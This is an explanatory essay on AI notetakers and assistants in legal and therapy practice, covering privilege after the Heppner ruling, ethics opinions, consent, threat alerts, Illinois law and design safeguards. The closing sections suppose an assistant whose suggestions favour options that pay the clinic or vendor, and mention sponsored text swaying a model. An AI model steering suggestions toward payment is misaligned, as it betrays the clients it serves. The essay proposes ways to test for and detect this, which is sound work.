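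Privilege covers communications but not the facts behind them. Suppose a driver tells her lawyer that she was holding her phone when she crashed. The other side can't make her reveal what she told the lawyer, but it can ask her under oath where the phone was.

### How privilege arises and is lost

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan applied the usual test for attorney-client privilege. A communication is privileged only if it is between a client and a lawyer, its purpose is to get or give legal advice, and the two intended to keep it confidential and did so. Courts apply the test narrowly because privilege keeps relevant evidence from them.

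Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can lose it by sharing the communication with an outsider, which is called **waiver**. Lawyers' secretaries and interpreters don't count as outsiders, and in *United States v. Kovel* (1961) an appeals court extended the protection to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs.

A second protection, **work product**, covers material that a lawyer, or someone working for the lawyer, prepares because they expect a lawsuit. It is usually harder to lose, because showing the material to an outsider normally forfeits the protection only if the opponent is then likely to get it. An assistant's list of suggested questions could therefore stay protected even if a court decided that the conversation wasn't.

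### The client who asked a chatbot

Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his possible defences after learning he was under investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had included information from his lawyers, had meant to discuss the results with them, and later did.

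Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim of privilege in February 2026. Claude isn't a lawyer, so the exchanges weren't communications between lawyer and client. They weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time let it train on what users typed and disclose data to others, including government regulators. Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer call, but because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards couldn't make them privileged. In a footnote, Rakoff added that Heppner had waived any privilege in the information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude.

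The documents in *United States v. Heppner* weren't work product, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. In another 2026 case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court protected a litigant's AI-assisted work product. AI Law Wiki's *News United States v Heppner AI Privilege 2026* attributes the difference partly to her having no lawyer and preparing her own case. The court also treated the AI as a tool rather than a person, and she had disclosed nothing to her opponent.

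Many more clients could make Heppner's mistake. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that clients increasingly ask AI for legal guidance before they see a lawyer, so the lawyer has no chance to warn them first.

### When the lawyer runs the tool

An assistant in a client meeting is in a different position because the client is talking to her lawyer and wants legal advice. The remaining doubt is whether the conversation is still confidential when the assistant is listening.

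| Part of the test | Client asks a public chatbot | Lawyer's assistant hears the meeting | Client's own notetaker hears the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between client and lawyer | No | Yes | Yes |
| For legal advice | No, according to Rakoff, though it was close | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | No, under the terms Heppner accepted | Depends on the vendor's terms and access | Depends on terms the lawyer may never have seen |

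Four things should matter most to a court deciding whether the vendor is more like a secretary or an outsider.

The first difference is what the vendor has promised. A contract that forbids disclosure and requires the vendor to warn the law firm about any subpoena gives the lawyer a chance to object. In its policy, Anthropic told Heppner that it might disclose data in connection with litigation even without a subpoena.

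A company is also harder to describe as a mere conduit if its staff can read transcripts whenever they like than if it processes the sound and deletes it.

Training on the conversation is worse for privilege, because the vendor is using the client's words for its own purposes. Hilary Bowman warns in *AI That Listens Like a Lawyer* (2026) of a gap between what vendors of general notetakers promise lawyers and what their contracts allow. Bowman runs Querious, which sells a rival product for lawyers, but a law firm can check this claim by reading the vendor's contract.

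Finally, a court may ask whether the lawyer needed the tool to give the advice. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might "arguably" have counted as the lawyer's agent, like the accountant in *Kovel*. This reasoning favours an assistant that the lawyer has chosen for the case over one that comes with the video software. A strict judge could still say that an assistant that only saves typing is a convenience the lawyer could have managed without. But lawyers could also manage without secretaries, and using a secretary is not thought to destroy privilege.

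New York also has a statute under which a communication doesn't lose its privilege just because the people who were needed to deliver it electronically could have read it. The statute plainly covers a company that carries a video call, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only takes notes on the call. Federal courts also apply their own privilege law in criminal cases like Heppner's.

The law firm Venable argues in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) that commentators exaggerate when they say using AI automatically waives privilege. That seems right, since Judge Rakoff relied on the terms Heppner had accepted. But in a footnote he treats typing privileged information into Claude like sharing it with any other third party, and an opponent could quote that footnote against a lawyer whose vendor has similar terms. Neither *Heppner* nor *Gilbarco* involved an assistant that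 a lawyer had brought into a client meeting.

### What bar associations tell lawyers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting their information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The lawyer also has to consult the client when the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case. These requirements go further than the Texas rules for doctors, which require only a notice that AI is in use.

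New York's recording law requires only one party's consent, but a New York City Bar Association committee concluded in Formal Opinion 2025-6, dated 22 December 2025, that lawyers must also get the client's consent. The committee based this on the lawyer's duty of loyalty and the rule against deception, because people speak differently when they know every word is being recorded, according to *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a summary by the legal research site Ezel. Lawyers need consent even if the software deletes the audio after transcribing it.

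The lawyer must also check the AI's transcript or summary before relying on it, preferably while the details are fresh. Someone may consult the summary years later, when nobody remembers the meeting. Firms should set a policy on how long to keep recordings, tell clients about it and follow it. The committee also pointed to laws in six other states on voiceprints, which transcription tools use to identify speakers.

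Ethics opinions are advisory, but other bars are taking a similar approach. In *AI Recording and Transcribing Tools* (2026), Wisconsin's ethics counsel, Timothy Pierce, also tells lawyers to get consent and verify the output. On 31 October 2026, the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which include a separate guideline on recording and summarising conversations.

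Lawyers have much less control when the client brings the notetaker. The New York City committee offered three partial remedies. The lawyer can ask the client not to record, warn her about privilege, or add a clause to the engagement letter saying that her AI's record won't settle a dispute with the lawyer unless she shared it promptly. The warning serves the client, while the clause mainly serves the lawyer, who might otherwise face a transcript of bad advice. A ban on recording partly serves both, which makes it hard to tell why a lawyer wants one. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1270* considers a clause that forbids either side to record without the other's informed consent, and notes that the state's rules neither expressly forbid nor authorise it.

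### Prompts during meetings and depositions

Querious makes live suggestions to lawyers during client meetings. GrepBeat's *Raleigh’s Querious Supports Attorneys With AI For Conversational Intelligence* (2025) describes how the tool joins a video call as a visible participant and opens a sidebar that flags legal issues and lists questions to ask. If a client selling a business mentions her staff, for instance, it might prompt the lawyer to think about employment contracts. After the call, it emails the lawyer a summary with suggested next steps.

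In that account, Querious avoided specific legal citations so that it couldn't invent any. Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, now lists applicable statutes among the sidebar's contents. A suggested statute carries the same risk of overreliance as a suggested diagnosis. ILTA, an association for legal technology, reports that Querious doesn't create or keep full audio or entire transcripts, but ABA Journal's *Legal Rebels Podcast* describes a tool that can generate a transcript. To protect privilege, a law firm would need its contract to specify what Querious creates and keeps.

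Other products listen to **depositions**, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. Filevine's Depo CoPilot, launched in 2024, follows the testimony live, points out inconsistencies and suggests follow-up questions. This is easier to justify than listening to a client meeting, because both sides are present, there is already an official transcript, and the lawyer's duty is to press the witness.

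Payment can distort legal prompts as it does medical ones. Querious drafts billing entries, and many lawyers charge by the hour. An issue the software flags may save the client from a serious mistake, or it may give the lawyer ten more hours of work that the client didn't need. Opinion 512 tells lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for time they actually spent, but they can still spend that time on a marginal issue the software raised.

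There is very little evidence about whether any of this helps clients. Medicine has randomised trials and audits of notes, but the public accounts of Querious only describe its features, mostly in its maker's terms. They don't measure how many issues lawyers would have missed without it, how many of its prompts are wrong or whether clients end up better off. Trials and audits would also be harder to run in law because researchers can't easily listen to privileged conversations. A lawsuit may take years and end in a confidential settlement, which nobody can compare with what a different lawyer would have achieved.

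### What to tell the other side

Lawyers also have calls with witnesses, opposing lawyers and others who have no duty to the client. The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2*, issued on 5 August 2026, covers AI recording of these conversations. According to the summary in Ezel's *New York City Bar Ethics Opinions*, the lawyer must disclose the recording and get every participant's permission, and shouldn't record without a good reason.

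That default also protects the lawyer's own client. Negotiations with the other side aren't privileged, and a recording preserves the lawyer's careless concessions as well as the opponent's. Some corporate lawyers now remove AI notetakers before a meeting starts, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Removing them at the end also matters, because the opponent may get the transcript if their notetaker is still connected when a lawyer and client stay on the line to talk privately.

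Under the federal rules, anyone who wants a recording of a deposition besides the official one must give advance notice. An assistant that makes its own audio recording would seem to require that notice, while one that reads the court reporter's live transcript may not. In either case, the lawyer should have to disclose only that the tool is listening, not what it suggests, because its suggestions reveal the lawyer's strategy. The witness shouldn't see the suggestions, because using them to help a witness answer is a form of coaching.

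### Does a full transcript help the client later?

A transcript lets a client reread advice she didn't understand the first time, and is strong evidence if she later sues her lawyer over it. It can also support an **advice-of-counsel defence**, in which a client accused of wrongdoing argues that she relied in good faith on what her lawyer told her. But a client who uses this defence gives up privilege over the advice, and the New York City committee warned that a recording can expose offhand remarks along with it.

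A transcript can also conflict with the official record. On 28 August 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery decided a case in which AI transcripts of board meetings differed from the approved minutes. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) explains that minutes may emphasise one reason for a decision while the transcript adds context.

Recording may change the conversation too. 2Civility, the website of Illinois's commission on lawyers' professionalism, argues that lawyers may become less willing to think aloud or admit weaknesses in a case, and that clients may withhold details their lawyer needs. It offers no data for this. The nearest evidence is the New York survey in which about half the patients expected to hold back about illicit activity, a subject defence lawyers have to ask about.

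### A client who changes her account

Suppose the driver from the earlier example is being sued over the crash. Early in the first interview, she says her phone was in her hand, but half an hour later she says it was in her bag. The lawyer's AI assistant keeps both statements with their times and flags the conflict.

The prompt is useful if it leads the lawyer to ask the driver why her answers differ. She may first have been describing an earlier stop at a petrol station, or the software may have transcribed her wrongly. She may also have realised that her first answer was damaging. Asking now lets her explain while she still remembers, but she may stop talking if the lawyer reads her first answer back accusingly. If the lawyer tells her which version would be better for the case before asking which is true, the assistant has helped to shape her testimony.

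As long as the conversation stays privileged, the other side can't get either version of her answer. It can still ask her under oath where the phone was and look for phone records. If privilege fails, perhaps because the vendor's terms were too loose or because she forwarded the transcript to a friend, the other side gets her first answer word for word and can use it to attack her testimony. A lawyer's handwritten note might have contained only the version she and the lawyer settled on.

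The two versions also affect what the lawyer may do. Lawyers may not present testimony they know to be false. Two conflicting answers don't prove which one is false, so the lawyer can still represent her and let her testify. But if she says that the first answer was true and she intends to swear to the second, the lawyer knows that her testimony will be false, and the transcript makes it harder to claim a misunderstanding. Outside court, similar limits apply to helping with fraud. *Client insists on lying in loan application?* (Hudson, 2026) reports on a new ABA opinion that recommends a "noisy withdrawal" in such a case, in which the lawyer quits and openly disowns the work already done.

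Keeping only her latest answer would be a poor solution because it would leave the software to determine which version counts. A summary could also keep the wrong one, as when two medical scribes recorded a splint that the doctor had mentioned and immediately retracted. It would be better for the lawyer to write down both answers and her explanation, check that she agrees with it, and let the audio be deleted on a schedule the firm set before it took the case. If the firm deletes the recording only after noticing the first answer, it may be accused of destroying evidence, which would also harm the driver.

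## What is different in counselling and psychotherapy?

A client tells her lawyer the facts so that the lawyer can use them, but in therapy, telling is often part of the treatment. A man who says for the first time that his uncle abused him may get some relief just from saying it to someone who doesn't recoil. If a microphone makes him hold back, he loses that chance of relief, and his therapist can't help with what he keeps to himself.

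Many clients already hold back in therapy. Kleiven, Hjeltnes and colleagues (2020), in *Opening Up*, interviewed 11 clients about their early therapy sessions. The clients had struggled to open up, partly because they feared the strength of their feelings and doubted their worth. So a client who agrees at the first appointment to be recorded may have little idea what he will eventually say.

A leak can also do unusual damage. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst quoted in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, points to child custody disputes, immigration cases and security clearances. HIPAA gives extra protection to a therapist's own notes analysing a session only if the therapist keeps them apart from the rest of the record, so a note that a scribe files in the ordinary chart doesn't qualify.

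### Do clients hold back when software is listening?

Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Kaiser Permanente's psychiatry service in Oakland, chooses not to use Abridge with her patients. She told The Markup that recording a session "changes the patient's demeanor". This is one therapist's belief, and she also bargains with Kaiser as a union representative. Several Kaiser therapists said they couldn't tell patients where the recordings went because Kaiser hadn't told them. Kaiser replied that it records nobody without consent, keeps recordings for at most 14 days and doesn't use the data to train AI.

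Marcucci-Morris also objects to how patients are asked. They often hear that the tool reduces burnout and gives clinicians more time with their families, so refusing can feel unkind. That is a particular problem in therapy, where a client may have come because she can't say no to people.

The largest study of clients' attitudes to being recorded predates AI scribes. Briggie, Hilsenroth and colleagues (2016), in *Patient Comfort With Audio or Video Recording of Their Psychotherapy Sessions*, questioned 390 people starting treatment at a university-based clinic. About 71% would consider being recorded. People with more symptoms of paranoia, or who felt more uneasy around others, were less comfortable with it. But discomfort was not significantly linked to refusing treatment, leaving early or doing worse.

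This is fairly reassuring, but the study compared comfortable clients with uncomfortable ones. Because it didn't compare recorded sessions with unrecorded ones, it can't show whether a recorder changes what people say. The clinic's clients also weren't deciding whether to send their words to a software company.

People sometimes stay aware of the recorder. *Being right vs. getting it right* describes therapists and patients referring to it mid-session, sometimes to change the meaning of what they had just said. Seven of the 17 family doctors in the Toronto study described patients holding back around an AI scribe, and about a third of patients in the New York survey expected to censor themselves about mental health. Neither study checked what patients actually left out. A clinic could find out by recording a random half of willing clients' sessions. It would then ask everyone, in a questionnaire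 the therapist never sees, whether they had kept anything back.

### Feeling better heard

Some doctors report the opposite effect. One of the Toronto doctors told Huang and colleagues, "My mental health patients feel they're more heard." The reason was that typing had made patients think the doctor wasn't listening.

A simulation in Dubai suggests that an AI scribe can help psychiatrists notice nonverbal symptoms. For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) held group discussions with eight psychiatrists and four actors after consultations with and without a scribe. One actor, playing someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, picked at a dress as a symptom. Psychiatrists using the scribe noticed at once, while those who were typing took longer. But the actors had no secrets of their own at stake,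 so the simulation can't show whether real patients would be as open.

The scribe also made errors that matter in psychiatry, where a patient's visible mood is a central finding. One note wrongly described a patient's mood as "euphoric".

A client could feel better heard when a scribe takes the notes and still say less. Therapists can also avoid typing during sessions without a scribe. Freud advised against taking notes during sessions, and the therapist in *Learning from tinnitus patients' narratives* wrote them up afterwards without recording the sessions. Compared with writing notes afterwards, using a scribe saves time but doesn't add eye contact. That time matters to therapists who barely have a break between patients, as Marcucci-Morris says of her colleagues, but an employer could also provide it by scheduling fewer patients.

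Recording more psychiatric symptoms doesn't necessarily lead to more treatment. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports on 20,302 annual check-ups in primary care, 5,076 of which had AI-written notes. The AI-written notes contained more psychiatric symptoms, but patients at those check-ups were less likely to be diagnosed with depression or treated for it. The study used existing records, so the doctors who chose scribes, or their patients, may have differed in other ways.

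### Scoring a therapist's technique

Software in this field often assesses the therapist as well as writing notes. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes one platform, Lyssn, that transcribes a session and scores the therapist on measures such as empathy and the share of questions that are open-ended. For cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, Lyssn also checks whether the therapist set an agenda and reviewed the client's homework.

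Such scores would be useful because clinics have no practical way to measure the quality of therapy on a large scale, according to *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*, the plan for a project involving Lyssn. Without such a measure, people with ineffective therapists may spend a year blaming themselves for not improving.

It is less clear that the scores track what helps clients. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* examined 1,573 sessions and found that clients disclosed slightly more just after a therapist showed empathy or asked an exploratory question. Language models rated both sides of the conversation, so part of this association could come from how the models rate. In a small controlled test reported in *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor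 Responses to Client Resistance* (2026), AI feedback helped counsellors reply better to clients who resisted their suggestions, but the test didn't follow clients to see whether they recovered.

### Suggesting what to say

The best-known early experiment with suggested replies, published in 2023, used AI to revise messages written by volunteers from TalkLife, a peer-support app. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revisions made conversations 19.6% more empathetic. That figure describes the wording and doesn't show whether the people receiving the messages felt better.

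A randomised trial at a Dutch suicide-prevention chat service found no clear benefit for counsellors from a tool that suggests replies. In the trial, reported by Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, some counsellors could ask the tool for five replies drawn from past chats that help seekers had rated well. They rated their ability to handle difficult situations at 7.54 out of 10, and counsellors without the tool rated theirs at 7.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 48 of the planned 74 counsellors took part.

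Timing was a large part of the problem. Of 180 requests, only 64 came at a suitable moment. Many of the others came after the counsellor had replied or while the other person was still typing. Of the 64 well-timed requests, 53 produced at least one usable suggestion. Salmi and colleagues propose that the tool could offer suggestions automatically when a counsellor has been inactive for a while. But a counsellor may be silent because she is thinking, or because the other person needs a moment.

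A much larger deployment began in March 2025 at a WhatsApp crisis line in India, where counsellors can ask an AI to draft a complete reply. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, surveyed 56 of the counsellors. All but one found the AI helpful, and 78.6% said it reduced their stress. One counsellor completely changed their view of a case when the AI picked up that the client's husband was absent. Others complained that the AI moved on to coping techniques before the client had finished explaining what was wrong.

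Among the 27,778 drafts that counsellors changed substantially, they removed a question from more than half and an expression of empathy from a third. They added empathy to only 7.5%. These counsellors often did not want more empathetic wording, which was the measure of success in the 2023 experiment.

Pham and colleagues set aside 70.5% of the messages because the counsellor had either rejected the AI's draft or barely changed it. That figure combines the two responses, so it is hard to tell how often counsellors sent the draft almost unchanged. The study didn't measure what happened to the clients.

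Some clients already worry about whether they are talking to a person. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,777 chats that counsellors at the same helpline had handled without AI. Clients suspected AI in 1,157 of them, and the monthly share of such chats rose from 0.8% to 2.6% in under a year. In 250 of these chats the client said they wanted a human, and in two the client said they wanted an AI. When counsellors reassured suspicious clients, more than half became less suspicious.

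Unlike those counsellors, a counsellor who sends AI drafts can't truthfully say that no AI is involved. She could say that she is a person, that she reads everything and that software sometimes suggests wording. Nobody has tested how people in crisis react to that answer.

All these tools read typed messages and respond only when the counsellor asks. In a spoken session, the therapist has less time to read a suggestion, and a client in the room can see the therapist look at the screen. *Behavioral Nudges to Enhance Fidelity in Telehealth Sessions (BENEFITS)* describes a planned trial of prompts for therapists in video sessions. The trial would cover up to 720 sessions, but its main measure is whether therapists follow the structure of CBT.

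### A threat the therapist judged differently

Suppose a man tells his therapist that he could kill his brother for selling their mother's house. The software flags this as a threat, but the therapist, who has known him for two years, thinks he is just angry.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously endangers. Many other states now require or allow therapists to break confidentiality for this reason. The California duty covered dangers a therapist should have recognised, so if she dismisses an AI assistant's alert about a patient, that could later count against her. She therefore has a reason to report the patient even if she thinks he is harmless.

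| Who gets the alert | What it could catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist | A remark she missed or forgot | It doesn't help if she has misjudged the danger |
| A clinical supervisor as well | A misjudgement by the therapist | A stranger reads the client's words without knowing him |
| The clinic's managers | A therapist who keeps dismissing serious alerts | Fear of lawsuits may lead to needless reports |
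| The police or the brother | A danger the clinic fails to act on | A false alarm can ruin the client's life and end his therapy |

The harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a serious threat, and the software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions, or about 100. Checking each false alarm takes a therapist a minute or two, but if the alarms go to the police, officers may visit about 100 harmless people.

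People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can have horrifying, unwanted thoughts of hurting their own baby, with no wish to act on them. They need to describe these thoughts to get help, but may never do so if they expect a listening AI assistant to report them.

If the assistant detects possible danger in what a client says, it should alert the therapist first, discreetly and before the client leaves, because she can ask him what he meant. The alert should show his exact words, since she would have little way to check a danger score. If she dismisses a serious alert, she should write down why, and an experienced clinician should read the alert and her reasons the same day. Only a person should decide to contact anyone outside the clinic. Clients should know from the start that a second clinician may read their words, though some will say less as a result.

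Crisis counsellors disagree about how much such software helps when clients are at risk. In the Indian survey, 19.6% said the AI was most helpful in suicide and self-harm cases, while 14.3% said it was least helpful in them. Only 45% of counsellors with under six months' experience thought it helped to keep clients safe, although beginners presumably need such help most.

An assistant might notice signs of abuse that the therapist misses. For example, a mother complaining about homework might mention that her husband "uses the belt" on their son. American therapists generally have to report a reasonable suspicion of child abuse themselves, so a prompt alert could protect the child and give the therapist less discretion to delay reporting. When the victim is an adult, the decision to seek help is usually hers. An alert sent to anyone but the therapist could put her in more danger if her partner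 finds out.

### When the employer sees the scores

Suppose a clinic ranks its therapists by their session scores and uses the ranking to set pay. A client arrives the day after his son died. His therapist sets aside the agenda and the homework and listens. If the score counts the parts of a standard CBT session, as the planned video trial will, she loses points for doing the right thing. Averaging over many sessions would make one such day matter less, but a therapist who takes more clients in crisis would still score lower, and might start avoiding them.

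Therapists may also find it hard to refuse the software. Marcucci-Morris says that when Kaiser investigates therapists for late notes, managers often recommend Abridge as a way to avoid further discipline. This example concerns note-writing, but the same pressure could apply to scoring.

Keeping all scores from employers would protect poor therapists as well as good ones. A reasonable compromise is to give the scores to the therapist and a clinical supervisor. If the scores stay low, the supervisor could listen to several sessions, with the clients' permission, and report a judgement to the employer. This takes much more of the supervisor's time than reading a ranking, but someone who listens can tell grief from neglect. Clients would also need to know about the scoring, since their consent to help with notes doesn't cover assessing the therapist.

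### What Illinois requires

In August 2025 Illinois passed a law on AI in therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Before a licensed therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with notes or similar tasks, she must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. She then needs the client's written consent, which the client can withdraw later. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

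These rules are much stricter than common practice elsewhere. The sample script in The Carlat Report's *How to Use AI Scribes in Psychiatry* ends with a spoken request for the patient's permission. Under this law, an Illinois therapist couldn't rely on spoken consent, but a psychiatrist apparently could, because the law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians.

The Act also forbids therapists to let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states". The last ban could cover software that estimates suicide risk from what a client says, and estimating that risk is one of the stronger reasons for having software listen. Flagging an explicit threat may be different, because the software only has to recognise the words.

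The Act is also unclear about suggested replies. It allows AI to generate treatment recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them, but otherwise limits AI to support tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication. A draft reply that the therapist reads and sends could count as either a reviewed recommendation or therapeutic communication.

Illinois exempts peer support from its limits on AI in therapy. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) tested a system that gave 12 peer supporters live suggestions and displayed a simulated client's emotions. An Illinois therapist probably couldn't use such a display, although a volunteer with less training could.

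Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) describes the Act as similar to recent efforts in Utah and Colorado. Professional guidance on recording is older and more general. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy advises therapists to make sure clients understand what they are agreeing to, discuss alternatives with them, and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. This advice suits AI scribes well, but therapists can follow it only if their employers tell them what happens to the recordings.

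### Couples and groups

AI platforms already process therapy sessions that include more than one client. *A Comparison Between Clinical Guidelines and Real-World Treatment Data* used 17,607 sessions from one such platform, Eleos Health. The sessions came from programmes that offered individual, group and couples therapy.

In couples therapy, both clients may want the same recording for opposite reasons. In a later custody dispute, one might look for the session in which the other admitted to drinking. Even a summary can cause trouble, since "he withdraws when she criticises" can be read as blaming either of them. If one partner withdraws consent halfway through treatment, the clinic can stop recording, but deleting that partner's words from earlier sessions would leave half a conversation. The couple should agree at the start who can see the record and what happens to it if they separate.

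Abuse is the most dangerous case. If the software flags something a frightened wife has said, the alert mustn't appear on a screen her husband can see or in a note he can open at home. The therapist should be able to speak to her alone, with the recording off.

In group therapy, members usually promise to keep one another's secrets, but they don't have the therapist's professional duty to do so. If the software confuses two voices, it may put one member's confession of drug use in another's medical record. Each member's note should leave out what the others said, which is difficult when the session was about how they responded to one another.

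Asking group members for consent in front of each other puts pressure on anyone who wants to refuse. The therapist could ask each member privately beforehand and, if anyone objects, leave the recorder off without saying who objected, but in a small group the others may guess. It is simpler not to record groups and to have the therapist dictate a short note about each member once everyone has left.

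## How can such a system be made and checked to serve the client?

Leaving the recorder off protects a therapy group, but it also rules out any help from the assistant. When a practitioner switches the assistant on, the client's protection depends on how the vendor designed it, who has tested it and who is accountable for it.

### Billing prompts after the visit

A vendor can show billing prompts only after the visit, so that a reminder about stable kidney disease doesn't take up a frightened patient's time. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot does this with its suggested diagnosis codes.

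Some billing prompts also help the patient, however. If the doctor has forgotten the kidney disease and it is getting worse, a reminder after the patient has gone home comes too late. The software should be able to mention the disease during the visit, but only when it would do so even if the diagnosis earned the clinic nothing. Prompts after the visit can also tempt doctors to add diagnoses that nobody discussed, which was the main allegation in the Kaiser Permanente settlement. To prevent that, the software could propose codes only for conditions the doctor addressed in the recorded visit.

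No study seems to have measured how much billing prompts change what doctors and patients talk about. A hospital that randomly assigned the prompts to test their effect on billing could find out by also listening to a sample of visits.

### Labels for prompts

A label saying that a drug company had paid for Practice Fusion's opioid alert would have warned the doctors who saw it. Labels take up little screen space, but they depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. A hospital could label a revenue prompt "quality improvement", for example. Labels also can't reveal a preference that the system picked up from doctors' clicks, because nobody put it there on purpose.

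The *Lancet Digital Health* experiment showed that sponsored text can still do harm once it reaches the model, even if it is labelled. Labels may help auditors more than hurried doctors. If the software logs every prompt with its label, including those it ranked too low to show, a hospital can count how often a sponsored prompt displaced a clinical one.

### Links from the note to the recording

One Toronto doctor couldn't tell whether the scribe had invented a detail or the doctor had missed it. If each line of the note linked to the recorded words it was based on, the doctor could have clicked and listened to check, and an invented line would have had no recorded words to link to.

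Links don't reveal omissions, because an omission has no line in the note to click. The software could highlight the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use, though many of these will be small talk. A link can also make a mistake look right. With the thumb splint that a doctor proposed and then decided against, the link would have played only the proposal, so links should also play the next few seconds. Doctors may trust a linked line too readily, as they trusted wrong answers with supportive sources in the dermatology study.

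### A recording light and a pause button

A recording light, like the signal that intensive-care staff at UCLA suggested, would warn people who walk in. The maker should wire it to the microphone's power supply, so that no software fault can turn it off during a recording. People joining by phone need a spoken announcement instead.

The client and the practitioner should both be able to reach the pause button. This is inexpensive to provide, though a patient may not like to press it in front of her doctor.

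### The doctor's view first

To reduce automation bias, the software could hold back its list of diagnoses until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. If this took 15 seconds per patient, a doctor with 20 patients would spend five minutes a day on it, nearly a third of the documentation time that scribes saved in the study of five American health systems. The software should still show urgent warnings, such as one about an allergy, immediately.

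The doctors in the dermatology study committed to an answer first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. This step therefore isn't a full defence, though the doctors might have done even worse without it. The experiment with mock jurors suggests it may also protect doctors in court.

Asking first doesn't work for a question the doctor has forgotten to ask. The assistant could wait to show that prompt until the doctor seems to have finished asking questions, but Penda Health learned that it has to appear before the doctor explains the plan.

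### Deleting the audio

Deleting recordings early protects patients from leaks and from uses they never agreed to, but it leaves patients and auditors with nothing to check the note against.

A hospital could delete most recordings a few weeks after the patient has had a chance to read the note, and keep a small random sample from patients who separately agree to it. A hospital with 100,000 visits a year that kept 1% would have 1,000 recordings. If 5% of its draft notes contained a serious error, it could use that sample to estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the estimate could still be off. The hospital should hold the sample itself and bar the vendor from training on it. Lawyers probably shouldn't keep such a sample, because of the risk to privilege.

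NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists questions for buyers, including whether someone has to start the recording by hand, whether the user can review the transcript after the software has written the note, and how long the supplier keeps each type of data. It also tells hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

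### A test for loyalty

None of these features shows whose interests the suggestions serve, but a buyer could test that with pairs of consultations that are clinically identical but differ in what the clinic or vendor earns. For example, the patient's insurer might pay more for each recorded diagnosis in only one version. Another pair might differ only in whether a drug company pays the vendor for referring patients to its trial. The buyer would play both versions to the assistant, set up as the hospital would use it, and compare the suggestions. The advertising experiment used much the same method, testing models on one case with and without an advertisement.

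Suppose the buyer runs 200 pairs, and the suggestions differ in 30. In 24 of those, the assistant suggests an option only in the version where that option pays. In the other six, it suggests the option only in the version where it doesn't pay.

Some differences are to be expected, because AI models often respond differently to the same input. But if payment had no influence, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 15 of the 30 would favour the higher-paying option. There are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, equally likely ways for 30 tosses to fall. The number of ways to get 24 or more heads is:

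593,775 + 142,506 + 27,405 + 4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1 = 768,212

Dividing the second number by the first gives about 0.0007, or one chance in 1,400. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about one in 700, so chance is a poor explanation.

The 170 pairs with matching suggestions don't affect that calculation, but they matter for estimating the size of the problem. Payment changed the suggestion in a net 18 of 200 pairs (24 minus 6), or 9%. If real visits resembled the test cases, that would be 9,000 visits at a clinic with 100,000 visits a year.

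A difference doesn't always mean the assistant is being disloyal to the patient. If her insurance doesn't cover a drug, suggesting a covered one may help her. Clinicians who don't know which version paid more should therefore review the 30 differing pairs.

The test would also miss software that recommends profitable diagnoses for every client, whoever insures them, because its suggestions would be the same in both versions. To catch this, the buyer needs a second set of cases. Each should contain two overlooked problems that independent clinicians rate as equally important, only one of which earns the clinic money. An assistant that serves the client should put the profitable one first about half the time. This second test is less conclusive because it depends on the clinicians' ratings.

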